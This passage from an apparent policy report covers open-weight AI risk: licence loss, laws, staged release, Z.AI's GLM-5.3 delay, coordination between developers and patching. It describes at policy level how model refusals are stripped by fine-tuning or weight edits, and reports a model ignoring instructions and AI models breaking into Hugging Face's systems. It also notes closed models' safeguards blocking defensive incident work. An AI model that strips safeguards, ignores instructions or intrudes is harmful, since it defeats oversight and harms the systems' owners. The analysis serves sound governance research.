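| 5 | 7% |

Licence terms often get lost because altering a model copies its abilities automatically but not its licence. The person who uploads the new version has to restate the terms, and many people leave the licence field blank. After seven successive alterations, outsiders could use public information to work out the terms for only 9% of the resulting models. Python packages, which list the other packages they depend on in a form that a program can read, do better. Xu and colleagues found that their strict licence terms weakened over the first two steps and then roughly levelled off.

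The researchers also simulated remedies. If Hugging Face made models with missing terms inherit their parents' terms, the seven-step limit wouldn't change until the site enforced the rule on more than half of those models, because many have no ancestor with recorded terms. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive default, worked better. Enforcing that rule on three-quarters of the models raised the limit to about 20 steps on average.

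These figures describe what people can see on a web page. Xu and colleagues point out that a restriction can remain legally binding after it is no longer displayed, and that a displayed restriction may be unenforceable. Restrictions are lost even more often when someone builds an application on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of code projects kept the restrictions of models with specialised AI licences, and a later audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), put the figure at 4.2%.

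Licence restrictions matter little to a fraudster, who is already breaking more serious rules. But they can be useful against companies, and they give a repository a reason to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face staff removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Their reason was that its use was clearly political, which the licence of an underlying project forbade. The case also shows that a clause written to prevent harm can suppress satire.

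### The laws and whom they bind

Laws can go further than licences because a state can fine a company or imprison a person who never agreed to any terms. The table shows the status of the main laws on December 5, 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status | If the offender is anonymous or abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers, and people who retrain a model on a huge scale | In force; the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Doesn't reach the offender |
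| EU ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery | Those who supply or use such systems | Applies since December 2, 2026 | Can still bind a known supplier |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained models | In force since January 2026 | Doesn't reach the offender |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Doesn't reach the offender |
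| UK offence on abuse-image generators | Anyone who makes, adapts, holds or supplies one | Passed in 2026 | Needs a suspect the police can reach |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | Platform duties since May 2026 | The platform must still remove the image |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Nobody, as it is guidance | Published September 2026 | Doesn't reach the offender |

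### Duties on developers

Under the EU AI Act, developers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for these exemptions, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. A licence like Kimi K3's, which requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement, probably doesn't meet this condition.

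The exemption disappears when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A rough rule for estimating the amount of computing is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 27 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or half the threshold. The largest open-weight models are very likely above it. But smaller ones, which are good enough for fraud and run on a home computer, can stay below it and keep the exemption.

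A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will use the model. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* confirms that recent delays to other parts of the Act didn't affect the duties on general-purpose models.

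SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law makes no exception for open-weight models, though it doesn't forbid publishing them. It also applies a form of the marginal-risk argument by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk information that people could readily get from public sources other than a model.

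New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In November 2026, the payments news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state had opened registration and could fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation. That fine is small for any company with revenue above $500 million.

Both state laws have a gap for open models. A developer can report an incident only if it learns of one, and the developer of an open-weight model has no logs. Some of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies that may have too little revenue for the laws to apply or no assets in the state for a court to seize. Federal policy doesn't fill the gap. The US government's risk review for advanced AI excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and an association of smaller companies, according to Tech Policy Press'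 *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models*. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main repository for open models.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and has no penalties of its own. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee believes open-source developers and communities should work together more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. Such guidance could matter a good deal, because Chinese regulators can pressure Moonshot or Z.AI in ways California can't. But guidance on prohibited uses still depends on users being willing to follow it.

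### People who alter models

A person who modifies a model can become its legal provider under the EU AI Act and take on duties for the changes. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that means further training on about 10 trillion. Someone who removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens uses about a millionth of that, and editing the weights directly may involve no training at all.

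The test therefore misses the alteration that matters most for crime. The guidelines are meant to spare small companies heavy paperwork when they adapt a model, so the test wasn't designed to catch it. A rule aimed at models stripped of their safeguards would have to depend on what the change does instead of how much computing it takes. Even then, an uploader using a false name could ignore the rule.

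### Image generators

The EU's new ban, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), comes closer to such a rule, but only for sexual imagery. It forbids suppliers from putting an AI system on the market if they intend it to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems made for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

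The rule for general systems covers misuse "without significant technical modification". A developer could be liable if its generator makes fake nudes on request, but probably not if the generator does so only after a stranger has retrained it. The stranger may well be liable for supplying the retrained version. The regulation's provisions on correcting misuse also take account of how a supplier distributes the system, and mention open-source releases. This seems fair because a developer can't patch other people's copies, but it means open developers have less to do after something goes wrong.

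Days before the EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The AI Act largely exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so police will probably have to rely on ordinary criminal law against someone who makes nudified images at home.

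The UK offence is aimed at that person. It covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program or file made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. An unmodified general-purpose image generator shouldn't count, but the custom models that the IWF found on a dark web forum clearly should. Police who find such a file can charge its owner even if the owner has deleted every image. This is useful against people in Britain whose computers the police already have reason to search, but it doesn't help identify anonymous offenders, and a maker abroad may never face a British court.

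Britain has also passed a law against distributing tools that make nude images of people without their consent. As of June 2026 the law was not yet in force, and Transformer noted that the United States had no explicit ban on distributing such tools.

### Platforms

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a victim's report and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This doesn't depend on finding the offender, so it works even against an anonymous uploader in another country, as long as the platform is within reach of American law. It is a structural safeguard in that sense, but it takes effect only after someone has seen the image.

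The Act covers images but not the models that make them. A victim can get a fake picture removed from a social network while the model that produced it stays on Hugging Face for others to use. Extending the removal duty to models made to depict a particular person would close much of this gap, since the victim could recognise her own name on the model's page.

Critics worry about abuse of the removal system. Indicator's *The real problem with the Take It Down Act* describes opposition from civil society groups and one commentator's fear that regulators could punish Wikipedia if trolls flooded it with deepfakes. A short deadline also gives platforms a reason to delete content before checking it. If the duty were extended, uploaders would need a way to appeal, though there would be little to dispute about a file that exists to undress a named woman.

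### Whether to hold the original developer liable

Most of these laws either don't reach the offender or apply only after the harm is done, so some people want to hold the original developer liable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting access to open models but argues that companies distributing them commercially should bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm. It cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The directive applies to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026, and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It isn't clear how courts will treat a company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid service.

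The case for holding developers liable is that they are the only identifiable parties who could have reduced the risk at little expense before release. Developers now know that people will remove their models' safeguards. They can filter training data and test altered versions of a model, but few have reported doing either. Criminals, even when caught, usually can't compensate their victims. If developers don't have to either, the victims bear the losses from a decision someone else profited from.

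AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), on the EU's sexual deepfake ban, argues instead that developers who take appropriate precautions and don't explicitly facilitate the abuse shouldn't be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems. Full liability would also amount to a ban on capable open models, because no known precaution stops a determined person from altering the weights. Careful developers in Europe and America might stop publishing models, while a foreign developer with no assets there could continue. Hospitals and small companies would then have fewer models to choose from, with little effect on criminals.

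A victim also has to show which model the criminal used, and usually can't. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm a year, and a precaution costing $1 million would prevent half of it. Society would gain $4 million from the precaution. But if victims can trace only one case in 20 to the model, the developer expects to pay $500,000 a year in damages without the precaution and $250,000 with it. It would spend $1 million to save $250,000, so liability alone gives it no reason to take the precaution.

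A duty to take specific precautions before release avoids this problem, because a regulator can check whether the developer tested a copy with the safeguards removed without knowing who later misused one. Liability could then be limited to developers who skipped those precautions. This seems the fairest arrangement, and the EU's rule for image generators already resembles it. The duty would still be hard to apply to hacking, because even a serious effort may reduce a model's abilities only slightly. A court would have to decide, for instance, whether Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro were a reasonable precaution.

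## Staged release and decisions not to release

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before it publishes the weights. Until then, it can withhold the model, sell access through its own service, or give access to a few people at a time and stop if something goes wrong. Staged release is a sensible use of that control only if the developer is prepared to stop before the last stage. Z.AI's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was probably too short to achieve much. Even withholding a dangerous model permanently may only delay misuse, because a competitor can release a similar one.

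### From a few testers to open weights

Thinking Machines outlined a scheme for staged release in July 2026, in the post that explained its decision to publish Inkling. Under this scheme, a few vetted organisations use the model first, then the public uses it through a monitored service, and the weights may follow. Hosted fine-tuning is a further step before open weights. Customers train their own versions of the model on the developer's machines but never receive the weights.

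| Stage | What the developer can learn | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | What the model can do in expert hands, and what defenders need to fix | Each tester's access, and the model itself |
| Monitored public service | How people actually try to misuse the model | Any account, and the model itself |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What the model can do after other people have trained it | Any account, the model and customers' altered versions |
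| Open weights | Whatever other people choose to report | Only the developer's own hosted copy |

Many of the first testers would be people who defend software, who could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Similarly, a researcher who discovers a flaw usually tells the software's maker before telling the public. Thinking Machines would also let vetted safety researchers study the weights directly, which it compares to crash-testing cars. The developer can end researchers' access at any time if they work on its machines, but it has to trust them to keep the weights safe if they take a copy away.

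A public service shows how a larger and less friendly group uses the model. But criminals who know the developer is watching may stay away, so the developer will probably see less misuse than an open release would bring. A short stage can also miss rare kinds of misuse. If one kind turns up every four weeks on average, the developer has a 39% chance of seeing it in two weeks (1 − e^−0.5) and a 95% chance in twelve weeks (1 − e^−3).

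Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than an ordinary service because customers may train away the model's refusals, but the developer can still monitor them, keep its filters running and cut off their access. Fine-tuning also helps defenders. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend this stage because it sells hosted fine-tuning through its product Tinker, but the argument seems sound.

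The company says the stages don't have to end in open weights. But it hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should pause the process, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Without conditions set in advance, a staged release can easily end up only delaying an ordinary release.

### Green, yellow and red zones

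The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI comes a bit closer to a rule. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from copies that somebody has stripped or fine-tuned for harm. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions, such as good documentation.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can offer a hosted service while it evaluates an open release, for example, or give access only to vetted researchers.
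- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, in a field such as hacking or biology. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society can withstand. A model can therefore move from yellow to green without changing, if software makers fix the flaws it could have exploited.

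Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open weights than for closed services because a company can exclude some users from a closed service, while an open release reaches everyone, including well-resourced teams. They would judge a closed model as the company runs it, with its filters and monitoring, and an open model by the most that a well-resourced team could get it to do with further training.

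Z.AI made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. The training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on a test of turning security flaws into attacks. Another team with similar resources could in principle have done the same.

Suppose society can tolerate 10 serious incidents a year from a model, and a closed service's safeguards prevent 90% of the incidents that would otherwise happen. The company could then offer a model capable of causing 100 incidents a year without safeguards. If it published the weights and the safeguards came off, the limit would be 10. In general, if a service's safeguards prevent a share s of incidents, its threshold can be

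1 / (1 − s)

times as high as the threshold for open weights. If the safeguards prevented only 20%, the closed threshold would be just 1.25 times as high. The case for treating open models more strictly therefore depends on closed services having safeguards that work.

These numbers are invented, and the framework doesn't supply real ones. It recommends an overall judgement of the four factors, which leaves developers a lot of freedom to put their own models in the zone they prefer. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This saves small developers a lot of work, but a model doesn't become less dangerous just because a closed one has overtaken it.

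### Z.AI's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. The Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3* says the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. Z.AI released the weights on August 28.

Z.AI had worked with universities and Chinese security companies, including Tsinghua University, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and Qi Xin. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects and submitted them to China's national vulnerability databases. But this work came before the delay, since Z.AI announced results of this kind on launch day.

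Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before other people got access. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment. Neither account describes the tests the partners ran during those two weeks or any changes Z.AI made as a result.

Paying customers seem to have had access for part of that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed subscriptions from $18 a month while the weights were still unpublished. Z.AI therefore ran both the vetted testing and a public service within two weeks.

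Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash differently. Users had already tried it under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who made it, before Z.AI confirmed its identity and published its weights. Flash has 320 billion weights, compared with 753 billion in the full model, so it is much easier to run. It also turned a known Chrome flaw into a cheap working attack in Anthropic's tests, so it needed careful testing too.

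The Hugging Face page for the full model gives detailed benchmark scores, including three for hacking, and a list of software for running it. It doesn't include results from Z.AI's two-week safety assessment. The page lists 410,074 downloads in a month.

The licence adds one safeguard. According to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the full model commercially. This requirement covers a few giant cloud companies but hardly any criminals. Flash has an ordinary open-source licence without this requirement.

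Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. But Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Supporters saw the delay as a useful precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. The framework that Concordia AI later wrote with Z.AI uses the release as an example of good practice. Neither organisation is an independent judge, but Wagner has a point, because a company that usually publishes quickly had accepted that hacking ability was a reason to wait.

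Critics doubted that the delay made much difference. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Z.AI's competitor Anthropic, judged that the model's lax safeguards had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

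Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't tell what the delay achieved. He also doubts that the release helps attackers as much as the headlines suggest, because even the most compressed version is 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford the hardware could have paid $20 for a commercial model. But he acknowledges that no provider can block someone who runs the model privately.

The timing of the outside tests suggests that Z.AI's two-week delay was too short. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own after 32 days. The security firm Irregular's results came after about two months and, according to AsiaOne, included the model repeatedly ignoring instructions. None of these could affect the decision to release. AISI had found that the best open model trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so the delay gave defenders at most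 roughly a tenth more time.

If GLM-5.3 belonged in the framework's yellow zone on August 14, Z.AI needed a reason to think it had reached the green zone by August 28. Better refusals weren't a good reason, because Anthropic later removed them for a few thousand dollars. A better reason would have been that software makers had fixed most of the serious flaws the model could find, but that usually takes longer than two weeks.

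### Publishing removal tests

A developer can test before release how easily its safeguards can be removed. Tse and colleagues call it necessary to test how dangerous a model becomes after harmful fine-tuning. They also want developers to try other kinds of tampering, such as editing the weights or merging the model with another, and they recommend releasing evaluation data alongside the weights.

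The most useful results to publish would be the cost of removing a model's safeguards and how well the model performs dangerous tasks without them. Performance matters more, because people can nearly always remove the refusals. Anthropic published both results for GLM-5.3 a month after its release. Z.AI could have afforded the same test during its delay, and if it had published the results with the weights, defenders would have known what to expect.

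Thinking Machines reported a test of removing Inkling's safeguards, but its post doesn't give the scores. Readers have to trust the company's judgment of what counts as "comparable" to existing open models, and they can't use the result as a baseline for the next model. A developer could publish the scores and the cost of removal without publishing the harmful training data or the model with its safeguards removed.

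Developers also have an incentive to attack their own safeguards only half-heartedly. Outside testers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in their inventors' tests, so outside testers should run removal tests too, with full access to the weights. *Beyond the Binary* argues more broadly that outsiders can't verify whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. It notes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

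### What withholding costs

Withholding weights hurts research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. They found, for instance, that refusals are concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, and that changing a single pattern in a model's internal calculations can remove them. They couldn't have done this work through a chatbot window. Outsiders also need the weights to check many of a developer's claims about its model.

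Other people lose privacy and local control. Tse and colleagues mention organisations whose data must stay on their own premises, places with unreliable internet, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect. Fine-tuning lets these users adapt a model without waiting for its developer to do it.

A few companies would also gain a lot of power, because if only they had the best models, they would decide who could use them, at what price and for what work. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that safeguards against hacking kept leading American models from helping Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model.

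It's hard to put a total value on these benefits. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 study that projected open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. But that figure covers software in general, and *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that there are few studies of open-weight models.

The benefits of releasing a model, like the risks, need to be measured against a baseline. When a developer withholds a model, users lose the improvement it offers over the best one they can already download. A hospital that wants help with medical notes may lose very little, while a security team facing attackers who use the newest models could lose much more.

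Intermediate stages can preserve some of the benefits of open release. Vetted access lets much of the research continue, and hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt the model, although they give up some privacy. Neither does much to reduce the concentration of power, because the developer still chooses who gets access. Published access criteria and an independent body to hear appeals would help.

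For most models, the drawbacks of withholding are probably reason enough to publish. A delay of several months seems reasonable for the few models that would give the public far more ability in hacking or biology than it already has, even though honest users lose something. The developer should reconsider the delay as defences improve.

### Ten developers deciding separately

One developer's decision to withhold a model may achieve little if others can build the same thing. Suppose ten companies each have a model too dangerous to release, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

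| Chance that each developer withholds | All 3 withhold | All 10 withhold | All 20 withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

For a 95% chance that all ten withhold, each would have to do so with a probability of about 99.5%.

Developers' decisions are not independent, because they see much of the same evidence and face similar public pressure. This makes them more likely to withhold together. If ten developers followed a single shared judgement that was right 90% of the time, all ten would withhold a dangerous model 90% of the time. But if they judge the danger separately, the company that most underestimates it is likely to release first, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

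Competition makes the problem worse, because each release raises the baseline for the next and can lead to several more. Something like this happened on a small scale after OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing. Within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. The two companies may have privately judged their models safe, but Özcan and colleagues complain that without a shared standard, everyone else has to take the companies' word for it.

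Withholding a model can still delay its release. Suppose ten companies have such a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing it in any given quarter. The chance that at least one does so in a quarter is about 65%, so the first release comes in about a quarter and a half on average. If only one company had such a model, the average would be ten quarters. The length of the delay is therefore a better measure of restraint than whether the model stays secret forever.

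### What an agreement could change

An agreement would have to make each developer much less likely to release a dangerous model. Suppose five of the ten developers are American and five are Chinese, and each has a 90% chance of withholding such a model. The chance that all ten withhold it is then 35%. If only one government raises its companies' probability of withholding to 99%, the chance that all ten withhold rises to 56%. If both governments do, it rises to 90%, so neither country can get most of the benefit alone.

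The two countries have different interests, though. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, while American companies lead in closed ones. If China agreed to an American request to stop open releases, Chinese companies would lose one of their main ways of attracting foreign customers, while their American rivals could carry on as before. Z.AI already presents GLM-5.3 as an alternative to having a few closed developers control advanced defensive tools.

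A fairer agreement would apply the same tests to both countries' models and restrict only those above a shared threshold. It would let companies sell monitored access while withholding the weights, and it would set a review date so that a delay didn't become permanent by default. It could also give defenders in both countries early access. Chinese software makers would then have a reason to support restrictions on Chinese models, since they also need time to fix their products.

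A breach would be easy to detect, because publishing weights is a public act, but by then people would already have copies. The agreement would therefore need checks before release, perhaps by testers from both countries running the same removal test. Governments might refuse to let a rival examine a model with advanced hacking skills. Each could instead test its own companies' models using a shared method, which would be weaker but more realistic. The agreement would also have to cover security at the companies, since a thief could publish weights the developer had withheld.

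International talks have produced little of this kind so far. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI without addressing the particular problems of advanced models. The declaration had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

A single holdout could undo much of an agreement to withhold models. If nine companies always withhold and the tenth has a 10% chance of releasing in any quarter, the average wait for a release is ten quarters, compared with one and a half if all ten independently had that chance. But if the tenth has decided to publish as soon as it can, the others cannot prevent a release by withholding their own models. The holdout also has more to gain when everyone else complies, because it would have the only open model of its kind.

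The agreement would then last only until the holdout caught up. If it was six months behind, defenders would have six months to prepare. Governments could extend that time by restricting the holdout's access to chips or by offering it money and customers in return for joining, but they would have to do so before it published its model.

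## Defences at the point of harm

Six months of warning helps only if defenders use it. Most crimes include a step that someone other than the criminal controls, and a defence at that step works the same way whichever model the criminal uses. An intruder has to get into somebody else's network, a fraudster needs a bank to move the money, and a person building a weapon has to obtain materials.

These defences stop a good deal of fraud. They could stop much more hacking if organisations installed fixes faster. They are uneven against biological weapons and mostly come too late against abuse imagery.

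### Patching and catching intruders

When somebody finds a security flaw in a program, its maker can publish a correction, called a patch, that each user has to install. An installed patch blocks attacks that rely on the flaw, whether a person or a model planned them. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports the results of Verizon's large annual study of data breaches. In the year to October 2025, intruders got in through such flaws in 31% of the breaches where Verizon knew the way in, up from 20% a year earlier.

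Users are slow to patch even the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of these flaws. The 13,000 or so organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. The credit rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Moody's used different data, so its longer times don't show that patching got slower.

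Attackers are much faster. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports an average of three days between a flaw becoming public and the first attack. AI may shorten that gap further. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In an open-source project, those clues can include the fix itself, which anyone can read before most users have installed it.

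Organisations are patching more, but their workload has also grown. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys gave Verizon. The number of cases to fix, counting each exploited flaw on each machine separately, grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27%. About 9% had no prospect of being closed soon. Qualys concludes that only automation can keep up, which may well be right, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for this work.

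Organisations can get much of the benefit of patching by starting with the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, report that attackers concentrate on a small share of known flaws. Of Rapid7's 43 flaws, 34 required neither a login nor any action by the victim, so companies should quickly patch machines that have such flaws and are reachable from the internet.

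If an intruder gets in, the victim can still notice and interrupt the attack. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that in the 2025 intrusions the company investigated, victims were the first to spot the intruder 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024. But the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock files and demand payment, 44% of victims learned of the intrusion from the criminals themselves.

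It isn't clear how well AI agents avoid detection. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, so its tests can't show how often a real security team would have caught GLM-5.2. Basic measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs help against both human and AI attackers. Good backups limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims said they didn't pay, though it's unclear how many had backups.

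### What lead time buys

The best open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months in AISI's tests. If organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, the share still exposed after t months is

0.5^(t / 2)

which is 25% after four months and about 9% after seven. The three extra months cut the number of easy targets by nearly two-thirds.

The table compares the simple example with two more realistic variations. One uses Moody's median of 87 days, and the other assumes that 9% of systems are never patched, as Qualys's records roughly suggest.

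| Lead time | Half patched every two months | Half patched every 87 days | Half every two months, but 9% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% exposed | 62% | 55% |
| 4 months | 25% | 38% | 32% |
| 7 months | 9% | 18% | 17% |
| 12 months | 2% | 5% | 10% |

If some systems never get patched, a longer delay eventually stops helping. Their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

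The calculation also assumes that the patches exist on the first day. If it takes three months to find and fix a flaw, a four-month lead leaves one month for installation, and 71% of systems are still exposed when criminals get the model. A seven-month lead leaves 25% exposed. Finding and fixing flaws a month faster is therefore as useful as delaying the model's release by a month.

A low average rate of unpatched machines doesn't make any one organisation safe. A company with ten machines on the internet, each with an independent 9% chance of being unpatched, has a 61% chance of having at least one unpatched machine. Patching protects organisations with few machines better than those with many, which also need to detect intruders.

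### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to use this lead time. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

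Open-source software was harder to patch because volunteers maintain much of it. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic (2026) gives later totals, which cover flaws of every severity up to November 2.

| Stage | Findings in open-source software |
|---|---|
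| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws, but Anthropic notes that users may not have installed the patches.

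The harshest assessment is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger omits details until a waiting period ends, which might explain part of the difference from Anthropic's total of 629. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, or that the project is preventing exploitation as intended.

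The public numbers leave out some fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without those patches being counted. But the numbers also make the findings look more useful than they are. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

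Unchecked reports of security flaws can be much less reliable than checked ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic had recently launched a scanner that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, which saves its own reviewers time but gives volunteers extra work.

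Companies that control their own code can fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. There seem to be too few people who can check a report, write a fix and release it safely. Paying more of them to work on important open-source projects would probably do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

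### Whether open models help defenders more

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them at least as much as attackers do. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives the example of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of an intruder's actions after closed tools had blocked the work. The company could do this on its own machines. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly says open models can be useful for examining private code that a company can't send to an outside service.

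*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that open models could also help organisations that can't afford to hire people to test their security. Z.AI made a similar argument for GLM-5.3, telling Baptista and Chen that smaller security teams should have advanced tools too.

These are real benefits, though NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips they run on, and one incident is a small sample. A closed developer can also reduce the problem Hugging Face had by relaxing its safeguards for verified defenders, as Anthropic now does through a dedicated programme. Defenders still have to apply and be accepted, which is hard to do in the middle of an attack.

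Attackers have some advantages that don't depend on which side has the better model. Zhang notes that they need only one way in, whereas defenders have to protect every system. An attacker can also try an unreliable tool and ignore its failures, while a hospital has to test the same tool carefully before letting it alter software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies the lack of standard quality checks as a reason defenders in critical sectors adopt AI slowly. A cheap open model may even increase a defender's costs if staff have to sort through more false alarms.

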